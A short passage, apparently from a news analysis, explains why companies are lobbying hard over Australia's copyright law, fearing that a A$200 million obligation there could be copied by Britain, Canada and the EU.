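The companies worry more that other countries would follow Australia. An obligation that costs them A$200 million there could cost many times as much if Britain, Canada and the EU copied it. This probably explains why the companies have put so much effort into the copyright law of a country of 28 million people, and why publishers in Washington and London are writing to its prime minister.
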